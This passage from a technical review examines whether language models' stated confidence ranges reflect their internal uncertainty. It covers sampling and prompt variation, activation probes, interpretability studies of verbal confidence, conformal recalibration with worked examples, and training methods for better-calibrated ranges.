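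A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Meyer and colleagues generated three more answers to each of their trivia questions and checked whether they supported the original one. All three supported the original answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. In these cases, including one where the model named the wrong boxer, rerunning the prompt changed the phrasing but not the misconception. Agreement between samples was also the worst of the signals they tested at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790.

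This makes the "excess" uncertainty in Kirchhof and colleagues' experiment look less like a fault. The reasoned summaries listed answers that Qwen2.5 72B rarely or never gave, which counted against them. But 74.1% of those summaries included the true answer, compared with 71.3% of plain answers. The summaries were about three times as long, so some of the gain may come from listing more possibilities. Even so, some of the alternatives that seemed to overstate the model's uncertainty were correct.

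Other measures of internal confidence are disputed too. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used three methods to estimate QwQ-32B's internal confidence as it reasoned about whether a sentence from a court opinion overruled an earlier decision. The reasoning contained open doubts and something close to a change of mind, yet the estimate based on repeated sampling was the highest of the three. Whether the model had expressed its confidence faithfully depended on which estimate the researchers used.

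A range much wider than the sampling spread is therefore not evidence of a fault, but a much narrower one is harder to defend, because the sampled answers show that the model could easily have given a number outside it.

### Which changes in wording should a range cover?

Prompt spread avoids some of these problems. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play survey respondents, shuffling the answer options and varying the phrasing brought its pooled answers 21% closer to those of real Americans. Changing the prompt evidently produces some variety that repeated runs don't, although asking the model directly for the distribution still worked much better.

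But a range shouldn't cover every change in wording, because some wordings add information. A good forecaster would give one probability for "Will the bill become law by June?" and another for "Will the bill, which lost its main sponsor last week, become law by June?" The range for the first question needn't contain the probability for the second.

Models respond to added evidence in a fairly orderly way. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) asked models for probabilities before and after adding evidence to the prompt, on 4,975 problems. A simple formula explained about 76% of the variation in the new probabilities. It multiplies each answer's old probability by the strength of the evidence for it, raises the result to a power, and rescales so that the total is 1. A power of 1 gives Bayes'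 rule. If two answers start out equal and the evidence favors one of them three to one, Bayes' rule raises that answer to 75%, while a power of 0.5 raises it to only 63%. Counting such shifts as instability would penalize a model for using the evidence in its prompt.

Other changes, such as a plain paraphrase, add no information, so any change they cause in the estimate is an error. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested several kinds of change on the same scenarios. Ordinary paraphrases had little effect, and real evidence moved the estimates in the right direction. Reordering the same evidence also moved the estimates, which it shouldn't have done.

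It is sometimes unclear whether two wordings of a prompt are equivalent. Kim and Kang cite a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the prompt attributes it to the user. Some difference might be reasonable, because who gave an answer can be evidence about whether it is right. Researchers who run the direct test would have to decide which wordings count as equivalent before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could explain away any answer that fell outside the range.

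Some of the variation in stated confidence may come from the request for confidence rather than the question itself. Stated confidence scored 0.99 for robustness when Xia and colleagues reworded the prompt that asked for the answer, but 0.91 when they reworded the prompt that asked for the confidence. A model's assessment of the question could stay the same while its use of the probability scale changes from one prompt to the next.

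A model that misreads an unusual phrase can't allow for that particular mistake in advance, but its ranges could allow for the usual size of such mistakes without predicting their direction. In Meyer and colleagues' test, equivalent prompts moved confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, while 4% to 9% of answers moved by 0.2 or more. Adding 0.05 to each end of every range would cover much of the ordinary movement but few of the large jumps. It also wouldn't show which answers were likely to jump, so the comparison across claims would still be needed to test whether the model has any information about its own instability.

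Users have a practical reason to want ranges to include this variation, because they normally see a single reply and can't tell whether another run or phrasing would have given a different one. Epstein and colleagues argue that a model's belief should include what it would believe in other runs, since otherwise any narrow range could be defended by saying that the model's belief was narrow in that run. The same argument applies to equivalent wordings. But this variation is only a minimum for the uncertainty a range should cover. If two equivalent prompts produce 0.7 and 0.8, at least one answer must be off by 0.05 or more, but if both produce 0.7, they could easily share the same mistake.

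A prompt could also ask a model to predict how much its answers will vary. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task in which a model predicts the probabilities it will give after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. A similar prompt could ask for the lowest and highest probabilities the model would give across ten equivalent wordings of a question. Unlike a range of "defensible" probabilities, this range could be checked by running the ten prompts.

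## Is a reported range read from the model's internal state or composed as text?

Comparing a model's range with its repeated answers shows whether the two agree, but not why. The model could write a range out of habit that happens to match its answers, or write one that doesn't match them but still depends on its uncertainty. To find out whether the range depends on that uncertainty, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model before it writes the bounds.

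Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that when a model is asked how confident it is, its reply is just more text, because training teaches it how people talk about confidence, not how often those people are right. If they are right, a model could produce "1.75 to 1.95 million" for Montreal's population by recalling a familiar figure and adding a plausible margin on each side, without representing how uncertain the figure is. This would also explain why some models' ranges barely change with the requested confidence level.

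The opposing view is that a range composed as text can still depend on the model's internal state. When a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, it generates text, but that text depends on what the model learned about France. A model with little information about a quantity may spread its probability over many numbers, and the bounds it writes could depend on that spread.

Both sides agree that a range is text, so pointing that out doesn't resolve their disagreement about what determines the bounds. The question is whether the model would give a wider range for the same prompt if it had learned less about Montreal.

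A reported range is read from the model's internal state only if the state that controls its width varies with how much information the model has. Finding something inside the model that controls the range isn't enough, because a habit of adding 10% to each side is also part of the model's internal workings.

### Predicting the spread of a model's answers

A language model processes text in a series of stages, called layers. At each layer, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these activations. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* used probes to predict how widely a model's numerical answers would vary.

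The main experiments gave Llama-2-7B lists of numbers to continue. The researchers took 4,096 activations from each of the last eight layers at the final comma, before the model had written any digit of the next number. They also had the model continue each list 100 times, and trained the probe to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the activations. For the 95% quantile, the training loss increased by 0.95 for each unit by which a sample exceeded the prediction and by 0.05 for each unit by which it fell short, so the best prediction left 5% of the samples above it.

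On new lists, the probe's interquartile range (the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles) closely matched that of the samples. Its 90% ranges contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the samples at each of the four number scales.

These figures measure coverage of the model's own samples rather than of the true values. If the model repeatedly continues a list with values near 10 but the real next value is 15, a probe can predict the samples perfectly and still miss the real value. The 90.9% therefore can't be compared with the coverage of ranges that models write.

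Part of this success was guaranteed, because the last layer's activations at the comma determine the probability of each possible first digit and so must contain some information about the spread. But Llama-2 writes one digit at a time, and a "1" could be the start of 1.2 or 1,200. The probes predicted the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time, so the activations also contain information about what follows the first digit.

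The probe was much less precise in the tails. For data between −1 and 1, its average error was 0.05 for the median but 0.40 for the 5% and 95% quantiles. A few extreme samples could account for much of this, but many individual ranges were probably still too wide or too narrow, which the average coverage doesn't show. Coverage also fell short on unfamiliar data. At the 90% level, a probe trained on real data had 82.1% coverage on data sets it hadn't seen, and one trained only on artificial lists had 67.7% on real data.

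A more basic limitation is that nobody asked Llama-2 for a range. Its activations contained information about the spread while it was continuing a list, but it might not use that information when writing bounds. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and checking whether the reply changes, as they have done for single confidence ratings.

### How models compute a single rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. A model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the request that follows.

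Those activations nevertheless affected the rating. Shifting them toward the pattern typical of high-confidence answers raised the rating, and shifting them the other way lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. The researchers also replaced the line-break activations for a question with a high rating with those from a question with a low rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had no such effect. Gemma apparently assesses its answer before it is asked to, then uses that assessment when it writes the rating.

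Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in ratings, compared with 10% for the answer's token probabilities, so the assessment isn't just a copy of token confidence.

This route is only part of the explanation. When Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt and stopped the model from using the line break as it produced the rating, the rating changed in at most about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked an irrelevant token. They could also predict ratings from activations at places where changing those activations had no effect, which is a good reason not to infer too much from the Llama-2 probe.

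An internal confidence signal can affect whether a model answers a question, as well as what it writes about itself. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that shifting Gemma's activations from low to high confidence reduced its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%.

Other experiments suggest that stated confidence has little to do with accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual rate. Another predicted the confidence the model would write. The two probes relied on almost completely different patterns of activations, with a similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.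 Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence.

Perpendicular patterns don't quite show that, because they can still carry the same information. Suppose one probe predicts a person's height from their left shoe size, and another predicts their weight from their right shoe size. The probes use different measurements, but their predictions rise and fall together. Gemma's ratings also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71.

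In a second comparison, with more worrying results, Miao and Ungar measured how activations differed between high and low confidence, and how they differed between high and low accuracy. The similarity between these two differences was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. If something similar happens with ranges, asking for an estimate and its bounds together may be a mistake.

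Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two small models that raise confidence in wrong answers. They concentrated on cases where replacing a model's wrong answer with the right one lowered the model's confidence. Removing less than 0.6% of the connections between a model's components eliminated 74% to 79% of its preference for high confidence scores over low ones.

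Replacing the activations of ten components with fixed averages cut one model's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018. But its Brier score afterwards was 0.161, about what it would get by writing "20%" every time if a fifth of its answers were right. The change may have removed the overconfidence without making the ratings better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Components that raise confidence in wrong answers are an internal cause of the rating, but they seem to reflect a general tendency to give high ratings more than an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

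Similar gaps appear in forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forecasts were correct 70% of the time when it gave them a probability of 0.93. A probe of the model's internal state had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. But the probe had the advantage of being trained on whether answers were correct. Adjusting the stated probabilities in the same way might close much of the gap without using information from the internal state.

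Training can strengthen the link between activations and stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a model to write the confidence that a probe predicts from its activations. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training on stated confidence changed the model's scores by different amounts on different questions, depending on information in its reasoning. This suggests that the model learned more than a format, although the researchers measured how much the scores changed, not whether they became more accurate. But in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a planned attempt to make Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence match the agreement between its repeated answers failed, and the training worked only after a later modification.

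### Why the results may not carry over to ranges

All of these experiments used single ratings or probabilities, so researchers would have to repeat them for ranges. When a model gives a rating, it assesses an answer it has already written. In Qin and Andriushchenko's format the lower bound comes first, so the model has no answer to assess when it starts writing. Gemma's method could work more easily in formats that put the best estimate first.

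Confidence ratings also use the same scale for every question, while the right width for a range depends on the quantity. A margin of 20 is large for a percentage but negligible for the population of Montreal. A model has to combine its uncertainty with the size and units of the answer to write sensible bounds, and nobody has traced that calculation. The model could instead write the lower bound and then add a customary amount to get the upper one.

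### Signs of convention

Models' preference for round numbers seems to come from human text. In *Beyond 0–100*, a revised version of *Rescaling confidence*, Dai and Wang (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 79% of the time when it gave its confidence as 100. When they changed the scale to 60–100, models' scores stayed near the top instead of spreading out.

Rounded scores can still contain information. In the same study, GPT-5.2 used only 21 of the 101 possible values, but its scores had an AUROC of 0.88.

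A model may also have finer information than the round number it writes. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's written scores with averages based on the probabilities of the digits it could have written. If a model gives 90 a probability of 60% and 80 a probability of 40%, the average is 86, even though it will probably write 90. The written scores took at most 12 different values on each data set, while the averages took at least 630. The same calculation for the bounds of a range would show whether two identical ranges, such as "80% to 90%", had different digit probabilities.

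Changing the role a model plays also changes its stated confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models to answer as experts, laypeople and other kinds of people. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about each group, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that stated confidence follows convention, though a model playing a layperson may be right to express confidence as a layperson would.

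Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different social situations, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. The calibration of the models' stated confidence varied greatly between situations.

The effects of tone are harder to interpret. *SteerConf* (2025) uses five versions of a prompt, from very cautious to very confident. According to *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which reproduces the wording, the most cautious version tells the model to give low confidence on almost all answers. A low score after that instruction shows that the model followed it, whatever its internal state. The milder cautious version, which only warns against being confident and wrong, is a better test of whether the score reflects that state.

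Most of this evidence concerns single scores, but some of it concerns the widths of ranges. The clearest example of a stock width is GPT-4o's repeated use of 0.1 as the standard deviation for correlations. In *Predictive Credit*, giving models fuller background information made their 80% ranges about 21% wider on average without improving coverage. In another set of forecasts from the same study, ranges for accuracy widened from 4.63 to 9.37 percentage points, while coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. If errors were normally distributed and every range had widened by this factor around the same center, coverage would have reached about 91%. So either the centers got worse or most of the extra width went to questions where it wasn't needed. A model could produce this pattern by giving wider ranges whenever the prompt is longer and more complicated.

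### Useful ranges and safe ranges

Human ranges follow conventions too, and one of them favors narrow ranges. In an experiment reported in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990), 44 students estimated quantities such as the year the University of Chicago was founded. They could choose a century, a decade, an exact year or something in between. Only 46% of their ranges contained the answer. Tripling the width of every range, by adding the adjacent range on each side, would have raised that to 75%.

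Yaniv and Foster argue that people choose a range's width to show how large an error they expect, not to include the truth with high probability. A very wide range, like the builder's "between a week and a year", is likely to be right but gives the listener little information.

They also asked people to imagine being a senator with two aides who had estimated federal spending on education. One aide said $20 billion to $40 billion, the other said $18 billion to $20 billion, and the correct figure was $22.5 billion. Only the first range contains the correct figure, but it is ten times as wide as the second, and its midpoint is $7.5 billion from the correct figure, compared with $3.5 billion for the second. In such comparisons, a model based on a trade-off between a range's width and its error relative to that width predicted which aide people would prefer to consult again. *Graininess of Judgment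 Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies that further support this trade-off, and *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) extends it to guesses in general.

If this account is right, convention and internal uncertainty can both affect a reported range. A speaker's expected error could determine which ranges are wider than others, while convention determines how wide they are overall. A language model that learned from such ranges could follow the same pattern, so its 90% ranges might be far too narrow and still depend on its internal state.

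A preference for informative ranges doesn't justify ignoring the requested confidence level. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* includes the objection that people may use something like 50% ranges in daily life but should widen them when someone explicitly asks for 90%. The same objection applies to a language model that gives the same range whatever level the prompt requests.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

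No published study seems to have changed a model's internal spread and checked whether the range it writes changes too. The table lists some experiments that could help distinguish the explanations, along with the result each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Experiment | If width depends on internal uncertainty | If width is only convention |
|---|---|---|
| Shift activations to make sampled estimates vary more, with the same prompt | The range widens | The range stays the same |
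| Move activations from an obscure quantity to a familiar one | The familiar quantity gets a wider range | The width still suits the familiar quantity |
| Change the persona or tone without changing the spread of estimates | The range stays the same | The range changes |
| Train a model on consistent figures for some invented towns and conflicting figures for others | Towns with conflicting figures get wider ranges | All towns get similar ranges |

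Shifting activations is the most direct test, but it might widen the model's ranges only by making its writing more hesitant. Researchers could check this by also shifting activations toward a cautious tone without changing the sampled estimates. If both shifts widened the ranges equally, the result would be little evidence that the ranges reflect internal uncertainty.

An intervention that leaves the range unchanged wouldn't settle the question either, because the same information may reach the reply by several routes. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests of Magistral, a reasoning model, disrupting the activations after the answer had little visible effect, apparently because the reasoning text carried the same information.

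With ordinary questions, a model could learn to give wide ranges for questions about beetles in a forest and narrow ones for questions about the population of France, without using any measure of its own uncertainty. The invented towns avoid this problem. If the researchers assigned the towns' names at random, nothing in the prompt would reveal which towns had conflicting figures, so wider ranges for those towns would have to come from what the model learned about them.

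## Can a model's ranges be corrected?

Correcting the coverage of a model's ranges doesn't require knowing how the model produces them. If a model's 90% ranges contained the true value for only 60% of past questions, its ranges for similar new questions are probably also too narrow, and software can widen them before anyone relies on them. The usual method, conformal recalibration, calculates how far to widen them from the model's past errors.

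### Learning the correction from past errors

The method starts with past questions whose answers are known. For each one, software compares the true value y with the model's bounds, l and u, and calculates

s = max(l − y, y − u).

If the range missed the true value, s is the distance from that value to the nearer bound; otherwise, s is zero or negative. Suppose a hospital wants 80% ranges for various percentages and has nine past questions.

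| Model's range | True value | s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 to 30 | 26 | −4 |
| 40 to 50 | 53 | 3 |
| 10 to 14 | 13 | −1 |
| 60 to 70 | 58 | 2 |
| 5 to 9 | 16 | 7 |
| 30 to 36 | 33 | −3 |
| 70 to 80 | 85 | 5 |
| 15 to 25 | 11 | 4 |
| 45 to 55 | 67 | 12 |

For a level of 1 − α and n past questions, the method takes the kth smallest value of s, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With a level of 80% and nine past questions, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest value is 7. The software moves both bounds of every new range outward by 7, so "35 to 45" becomes "28 to 52". Three of the nine original ranges contained the true value, and eight would have if widened this way.

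The new question's value of s is not yet known. If the question is of the same kind as the old ones, its s is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten values. In eight of those ten ranks, it is no larger than the 7 taken from the old questions, so the widened range has at least an 80% chance of containing the truth.

This argument holds regardless of how the model chose its bounds. The method also works on ranges that are too wide, like the ones Renda and colleagues found for salaries. In that case the chosen value of s is negative, and the ranges shrink.

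Higher confidence levels require more past questions, because there must be at least k values for a kth smallest to exist. A 95% range needs at least 19 past questions, and a 99% range needs at least 99.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if the old and new questions are exchangeable, as they would be if they had been shuffled together before some were chosen for the correction. A hospital would break this condition if it collected its past questions in one department and used the correction in another. Changing the model would also break it. *Range-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal ranges while training language models, points out that updating a model can shift its responses away from the ones used for the correction.

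One remedy is to give past questions different weights. If hard questions made up 10% of the old set but make up 30% of the new one, each old hard question can count three times as much. But someone must first notice the shift and estimate its size.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over questions. Epstein and colleagues' Fermi questions include the weight of all the ants on Earth and the force on a served tennis ball. A correction could leave the ranges for the ant question too narrow and make those for the tennis question far too wide, and still produce 99% coverage overall.

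The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of past questions that someone might have collected. With 30 past questions and a 95% level, the method uses the largest value of s. Coverage would average about 97% over many such sets, but it would be below 90.5% for one set in 20.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied several conformal methods to the scores language models give when grading texts. At the 90% level, coverage was generally close to the target for summaries, but most methods fell below it on reasoning tasks. The paper suggests that the reasoning data had too few examples. A small set makes coverage more variable, but rounding up k should keep average coverage from falling below the target. The shortfall could still be due to chance if all the methods learned from the same unrepresentative examples.

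Conformal recalibration also treats a simple mistake the same way as ignorance. Suppose a model misreads the units on 8% of questions and is wrong by a factor of a million each time. Recalibrating to 90% coverage can leave those questions uncovered, because it allows 10% of ranges to miss. Recalibrating to 95% allows only 5%, so if done on a logarithmic scale, it would move both bounds of every range by a factor of up to a million, and it would be better to fix the units first.

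### Adding a fixed amount or multiplying the width

Epstein and colleagues used the method above on ranges written as powers of ten. A correction of 2 widens every range by two powers of ten at each end, so "10^12 to 10^14" becomes "10^10 to 10^16". Coverage came close to the stated level for all three commercial models they tested. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average Winkler scores (lower is better), including those for ranges built from token probabilities.

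| Stated level | Model's own ranges | After conformal recalibration | From token probabilities |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

The correction cut the score by about a quarter at the 90% and 95% levels and by 54% at 99%. The improvement was largest at 99% because the original ranges there were hardly wider than at the lower levels, while the penalty for missing was ten times as high as at 90%.

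A fixed amount makes sense for exponents, but not for raw numbers on different scales. An extra 500 on each side is trivial for a salary and absurd for a percentage. Hobor and colleagues therefore divided each error by the width of the model's range. If the model's estimate is m, they calculated |y − m|/(u − l) for the past questions, took the appropriate quantile q, and replaced each new range with

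m − q(u − l) to m + q(u − l).

They report that q was typically between 2 and 5, and conclude that the ranges had to become 2 to 5 times as wide. But their formula adds q times the full width on each side of the estimate, so the new range is 2q times as wide as the old one, or 4 to 10 times. For example, a range of 17% to 23% around an estimate of 20% is 6 points wide. With q = 2, the new range is 8% to 32%, which is 24 points wide.

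The larger figure also fits the original coverage better. GPT-5.2's 95% ranges contained the true value 20% of the time. If its errors were normally distributed, those ranges would have to be 7.7 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. Making them five times as wide would raise coverage to only about 79%.

The formula discards any lopsidedness in the original range. An estimate of 20% with a range of 19% to 25% would also become 8% to 32%, even though most of the original range was above the estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a version that avoids this for models that score text. It divides the possible scores into segments at the model's predicted quantiles, then uses past errors to decide how many neighboring segments to include in the range. This approach might also work for a language model that writes several quantiles.

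Hobor and colleagues also had little data for each correction, because they corrected each combination of model, reasoning effort and data set separately, using 30% of at most 100 answers. With 30 or fewer past questions, the 95% correction depends entirely on the largest error relative to the range's width, so one very narrow range that missed could greatly widen all the others. They recommend at least 15 past questions, but with 15, even a correction based on the largest error guarantees only 93.75% coverage (15/16).

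### What corrected coverage says about the model

Multiplying every width by the same number preserves their proportions, so a range three times as wide as another stays three times as wide. Adding a fixed amount to every width makes them proportionally more alike. This loses information if the model's original widths were informative, but reduces the effect of misleading differences if they weren't.

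Suppose a model's estimates are off by up to 2 on easy questions and up to 20 on hard ones, and the corrected ranges have to cover every error. The table shows three sets of ranges the model might have given, as distances on either side of its estimate.

| Original ranges (easy, hard) | After multiplying | After adding |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5, ±5 | ±2, ±20 | ±15.5, ±20 |
| ±2, ±2 | ±20, ±20 | ±20, ±20 |
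| ±5, ±0.5 | ±200, ±20 | ±24.5, ±20 |

In the top row, the model's ranges are too narrow but their relative widths are right, so multiplying all the widths by the same factor gives much better ranges. In the bottom row, the model gives narrower ranges for the hard questions than for the easy ones, so multiplying makes the ranges for the easy questions far too wide. Coverage after multiplying is perfect in every case.

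Either correction would reach the target coverage even if a random number generator had chosen the original widths, so good coverage after a correction isn't evidence that a model has any information about its own uncertainty. Hobor and colleagues take their method's success as confirmation that the models' overconfidence is systematic, but the method would have succeeded even if it were not.

A better test would correct the same ranges in both ways and compare the average Winkler scores. If multiplying the model's widths gave lower scores than putting a range of constant width around each estimate, the model's widths would contain useful information. Neither study makes this comparison, although both have the data for it.

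### Ranges from token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues also tried building ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities instead of the bounds it writes. They asked for a single whole-number exponent and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1, then grouped exponents, starting with the most likely, until the group's total probability exceeded the requested confidence level. The range ran from the smallest exponent in the group to the largest.

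This raised coverage from 63% to 85% at the 90% level, from 59% to 89% at 95%, and from 64% to 90% at 99%. The ranges were still too narrow at 99%. Even so, the model's token probabilities evidently covered many correct answers that its written ranges missed.

However, the Winkler score got worse at the 90% level, and conformal recalibration scored better at every level. One likely reason is that a single unlikely exponent can greatly widen the range. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 50% to the exponent 13, 25% to 14, 13% to 12, and 5% to 22. The three most likely exponents add up to 88%, so a 90% range must also include 22 and runs from 10^12 to 10^22.

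The prompt for written ranges also allowed brief reasoning, while the prompt for token probabilities allowed only a whole number. Reasoning can commit a model to one interpretation before it writes its bounds, so part of the improvement may have come from removing the reasoning rather than from using token probabilities.

This method has the advantage of needing no past questions, though Epstein and colleagues also describe adjusting the token probabilities with a temperature chosen on past questions. But it requires access to those probabilities, and of their three commercial models, only GPT-4o-mini's interface provided enough of them.

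### Averaging ranges and asking for revisions

Other repairs use only the model's replies. Bahaj and colleagues tried several with GPT-4o-mini, with the following coverage averaged over five confidence levels.

| Method | Company finance | Medicine | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One range | 18.3% | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Plain average of three | 18.7% | 56.5% | 65.2% |
| Average favoring wide ranges | 19.5% | 56.0% | 58.4% |
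| Average favoring narrow ranges | 17.0% | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| New range proposed after seeing three | 14.9% | 51.0% | 58.9% |

Averaging was unlikely to fix ranges that were too narrow, because the averaged range is no wider than a typical single range. For example, averaging the bounds of three ranges with widths of 2, 4 and 6 gives a range with a width of 4. An outlying range can also pull the average away from the answer. Giving wide ranges more weight makes the average wider, but outlying ranges with very large numbers also tend to be wide, so they get the most weight.

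Of the averaging methods, the one that favored narrow ranges performed worst. Bahaj and colleagues weighted each range by 1 divided by its width, so two ranges with widths of 2 and 8 produce one with a width of 3.2, while an unweighted average would produce one with a width of 5. This weighting might be sensible if the model had better information in the runs that produced narrow ranges, but the low coverage suggests that it didn't.

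When asked to improve on its earlier ranges, the model proposed ranges with coverage 3 to 9 points lower than that of single ranges. Showing it nine earlier ranges instead of three raised coverage slightly, but coverage was still below that of a single range in every subject. Bahaj and colleagues contrast this with research in which people's ranges improved after they saw other people's answers.

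A prompt that didn't ask for the most likely range might do better. Hobor and colleagues suggest putting calibration examples in the prompt, but they didn't test this. If the prompt included how often the model's earlier ranges had missed the true value, the model might widen its next one.

### Training models to give better ranges

All of these repairs leave the model unchanged, but reinforcement learning could change how it writes ranges. During this training, the model answers a question several times, software gives each answer a score called a reward, and answers with higher rewards become more likely. Qin and Andriushchenko propose using the logarithmic Winkler score as the reward, because a model can't improve its expected score by giving bounds that differ from its own estimates.

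Nobody seems to have published results from training a language model this way to write ranges. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses a weighted interval score as one of six rewards, along with rewards for coverage and excess width, but the models it trains analyze tables of data.

Such training could improve coverage without teaching the model to recognize hard questions. A model that couldn't tell them from easy ones would score best by giving every range the same large width on the logarithmic scale. The scoring also penalizes mistakes about units so heavily that a model could greatly improve its score just by making fewer of them.

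The closest results come from training models on whole distributions. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) had a model make 12 predictions for each question and scored them together with the continuous ranked probability score. Each prediction's reward was how much it improved the set's score. If the true value is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8, the 8 earns 0.36 because it is the only prediction above the true value. The 3 earns only 0.11, even though it is closer.

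This training gave better-calibrated uncertainty estimates than training the model to reproduce the correct answers or rewarding each prediction separately, and it also reduced prediction errors. The method makes the variation between a model's answers a better guide to its errors, but the model never writes a range. Park and colleagues trained on each task separately, so the results don't show whether a model trained to predict the properties of molecules would give better ranges for the running times of programs.

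In *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B forecast how much faster or slower a piece of code would run than a reference version. It wrote out its uncertainty by giving a probability to each of eight ordered categories. Software can turn these probabilities into a range at any confidence level by cutting the same share of probability from each end.

Khan and colleagues compared three rewards. One depended only on whether the most likely category was correct. The other two added a Brier score or a continuous ranked probability score, which penalizes probability more the further it is from the true category.

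| Training reward | Calibration error | Forecast error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correctness only | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.335 | 0.773 |
| Correctness and ranked probability score | 0.416 | 0.743 |

Calibration improved with every reward, but the forecasts became less accurate. The ranked probability score, the reward most similar to a score for ranges, improved calibration the least. That may be partly because the calibration measure uses only the probability of the most likely category, so it would not reflect improvements in the rest of the distribution. The test used new pieces of code, but they came from the same six programming tasks as the training examples.

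The evidence that training carries over to new subjects is better for single confidence scores than for ranges. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a Brier score for stated confidence. According to the MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, this reduced calibration error by up to 90%, and the benefits extended to tasks the model had not seen in training.

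*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) has the most relevant test of numerical estimates on new subjects and wordings. It trains a model to make estimates while a second component, the critic, learns to predict how large the errors will be. The critic's confidence matched the errors better than the model's written confidence or its token probabilities did, even when the language or the subject changed. This suggests that training can produce a measure of numerical uncertainty that works beyond the original questions. But the measure comes from the critic, and a model would still have to learn to turn it into suitable bounds.
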